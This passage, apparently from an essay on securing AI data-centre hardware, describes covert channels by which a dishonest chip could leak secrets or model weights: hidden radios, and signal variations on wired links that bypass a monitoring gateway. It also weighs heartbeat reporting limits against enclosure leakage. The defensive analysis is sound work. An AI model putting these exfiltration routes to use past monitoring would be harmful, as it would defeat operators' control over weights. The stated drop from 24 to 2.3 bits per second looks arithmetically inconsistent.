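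Data-centre accelerators don't need Wi-Fi, so a host can refuse any server that contains a radio and search for hidden radios. A dishonest chip might also leak secrets over a wired link by varying the electrical or optical signal without changing the data. The gateway would remove these variations from the reports by sending them with its own transmitter, but it wouldn't affect signals on a cable that bypasses it.

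Physical channels therefore belong in the inventory and count towards the same limits as the heartbeats. Reporting once a day instead of every minute cuts what the heartbeats could leak from 24 bits per second to 2.3. If the host can guarantee only that its enclosures leak less than 5,000 bits per second, that cut would barely change how soon the weights could leak, and the money would be better spent on improving the enclosures.
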